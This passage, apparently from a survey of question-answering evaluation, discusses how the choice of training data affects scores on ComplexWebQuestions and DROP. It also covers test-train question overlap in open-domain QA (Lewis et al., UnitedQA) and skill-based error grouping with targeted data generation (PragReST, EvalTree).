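| Nothing else | – | – | 27.1 | 17.1 |

For performance on ComplexWebQuestions, training on similar text and training on similar reasoning look about equally important. Switching TriviaQA's text from Wikipedia pages to snippets, with the same questions, adds 3.2 points. Switching from SQuAD to HotpotQA, which keeps Wikipedia text but adds multi-hop questions, adds 3.5. Training on TriviaQA with snippets beat training on HotpotQA by 4.2 points, which seems to favor similar text, but trivia questions tend to combine several clues in one sentence, so TriviaQA may also have covered part of the reasoning.

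On DROP, HotpotQA is clearly the best source of training data, which Talmor and Berant attribute to multi-hop reasoning. The older model DocQA shows the same pattern, scoring 7.7 after training on HotpotQA and at most 3.0 after training on anything else. But HotpotQA's advantage disappears once the models train on DROP's own examples. SQuAD is then the best source and HotpotQA the worst, although differences of a point or so mean little. BERT evidently learned from DROP's own examples whatever it had learned about DROP from HotpotQA.

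The low scores on ComplexWebQuestions are not good evidence that BERT couldn't combine conditions. The smaller BERT scored 20.7 after training on 375,000 examples from five datasets. In the MRQA competition, the organisers, Fisch and colleagues, trained the smaller BERT on a similar mixture plus Natural Questions, and it scored 47.4 on their version of ComplexWebQuestions. They had kept only questions with a single answer that occurs in the passage, and all of these were of the types that chain facts or combine conditions. Much of the difference probably comes from questions that couldn't be answered from the snippets, which neither more training questions nor a better model would fix.

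### Questions that repeat the training data

In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) measured coverage one question at a time by checking how many test questions had a near-copy in the training data. In open-domain question answering, a system gets no passage and must search for one or answer from memory.

A program compared the test answers with the training answers and found that 58% to 72% of the test answers, depending on the dataset, also occurred in training. To compare the questions, three annotators read 1,000 from each test set alongside up to 50 training questions with similar answers, and looked for paraphrases. They found one for 32.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions, a smaller set of search queries. Most of the paraphrases were close copies, such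 as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

In *UnitedQA*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2021) later tested their own systems on the same groups of questions. This table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, known answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedQA, selects spans | 51.8 | 69.4 | 45.1 | 37.6 |
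| UnitedQA, writes answers | 52.3 | 72.2 | 45.4 | 34.0 |
| FiD, writes answers | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR, selects spans | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| BART, no search | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copy the answer of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

On test questions that repeat training questions, copying the training answer works as well as DPR, which searches Wikipedia and reads what it finds. When neither the question nor the answer appeared in training, DPR scores 50 points lower and BART gets almost every question wrong.

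Missing training questions do not cause all of this loss. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and famous people, will mostly fall into the groups with overlap, so the last column probably contains more obscure questions. DPR also has to find the right passage, so the loss may come from retrieval instead of reading.

Lewis and colleagues also measure something much narrower than whether the training data covers a type of question. "Who led the conquest of the Incas?" counts as new if no training question asks for that fact, even if thousands begin with "who led". The results therefore show how much systems gain from training on a particular question, but not how much a span model would gain from a hundred other summary questions. They do suggest caution about in-domain scores on datasets whose builders split the questions at random, because some of the apparent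 drop in score on another dataset may just be the loss of repeated questions.

Cheng and colleagues come closer to measuring question types. They collected 1,800 new questions in the same way as Natural Questions and grouped them by question word. Both of their systems did best on "who" questions and worse on "what" questions. The researchers think the systems likely did best on "who" questions because these make up a large share of the training data. They attribute the difficulty of "what" questions to the answers, which can play many more grammatical roles in a sentence.

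They give no counts for the training data, and another explanation fits equally well. The answer to a "who" question is usually a name, and names are easy to spot, as Sen and Saffari showed with a rule that returns the first person in the passage.

The system that writes its answers did relatively well on questions about time and the span-selecting system did not, although both had trained on the same questions. Missing training questions therefore can't explain the difference. It must come from the models, which differ in their initial training as well as in how they produce answers.

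### Grouping errors by skill and collecting data to match

Language models can now sort errors into types, a task that used to require human readers. In *PragReST* (2026), a language model reads batches of wrong answers to questions about implied meaning and proposes recurring kinds of failure, such as missing the point of a joke. This is much faster than reading by hand, but it looks only at errors, the weakness Errudite was designed to avoid.

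In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used right answers as well as wrong ones and went on to collect training data. Their method has GPT-4o mini describe the skill each test question requires, without mentioning the question's content. A program groups similar descriptions and splits each group into smaller ones to build a tree from broad skills to narrow ones. It then looks for groups where the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. If accuracy on a broad group such as algebra is low only because of one subgroup, the program reports only that subgroup.

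EvalTree tested its sorting of questions on invented results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses in mathematics. In one version, the model got an ordinary question right 70% of the time and a question involving one weakness 14% of the time. The questions EvalTree flagged matched the affected ones with an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.64 and 0.52 for two earlier methods. The sorting is therefore useful but far from exact, even when the weaknesses are large.

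In the main experiment, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 128 new problems, with solutions, aimed at a particular model's weaknesses. They fine-tuned that model on the problems and tested it on questions that had not been used to find the weaknesses. For comparison, they did the same with 128 problems written from a general description of the benchmark.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | After 128 targeted examples |
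|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on MATH (competition mathematics) | 48.7 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on DS-1000 (data-science code) | 29.2 | 36.9 |

On MATH, the targeted examples raised scores 2.5 times as much as the untargeted ones, which implies a gain of about 1.5 points without targeting. The targeted examples also did slightly better than the same number of questions taken from the benchmark itself. The scores are averages over five training runs with standard errors of about 0.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains.

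Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the five-step test, because it has precise groups, a comparison with untargeted data and new test questions. GPT-4o mini wrote both sets of solutions, so the comparison also rules out the explanation that the model just learned GPT-4o mini's way of setting out a solution.

But the targeted problems are also likely to be harder, since they cover skills on which the model scored below 40%, and hard problems may teach more whatever their subject. Training on equally hard problems that cover skills the model already had would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of targeting. Zeng and colleagues report accuracy only on the whole test, so it isn't certain that the weak skills improved most.

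When Zeng and colleagues built the tree with a different clustering method, accuracy after training was about the same as before on MATH (52.9%) but lower on DS-1000 (33.4%). Poorly defined question types can therefore hide part of the benefit of targeted data.

Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and neither benchmark tests reading comprehension. Llama 3.1 had already been trained on a lot of mathematics before this experiment, so the 128 problems probably brought out skills it had partly learned. A BERT model trained on almost no summary questions might need many more examples. Running the experiment for summary and multi-condition questions would require a few hundred new examples of each type, an equal number of equally hard questions of other types, and separate scores for each.
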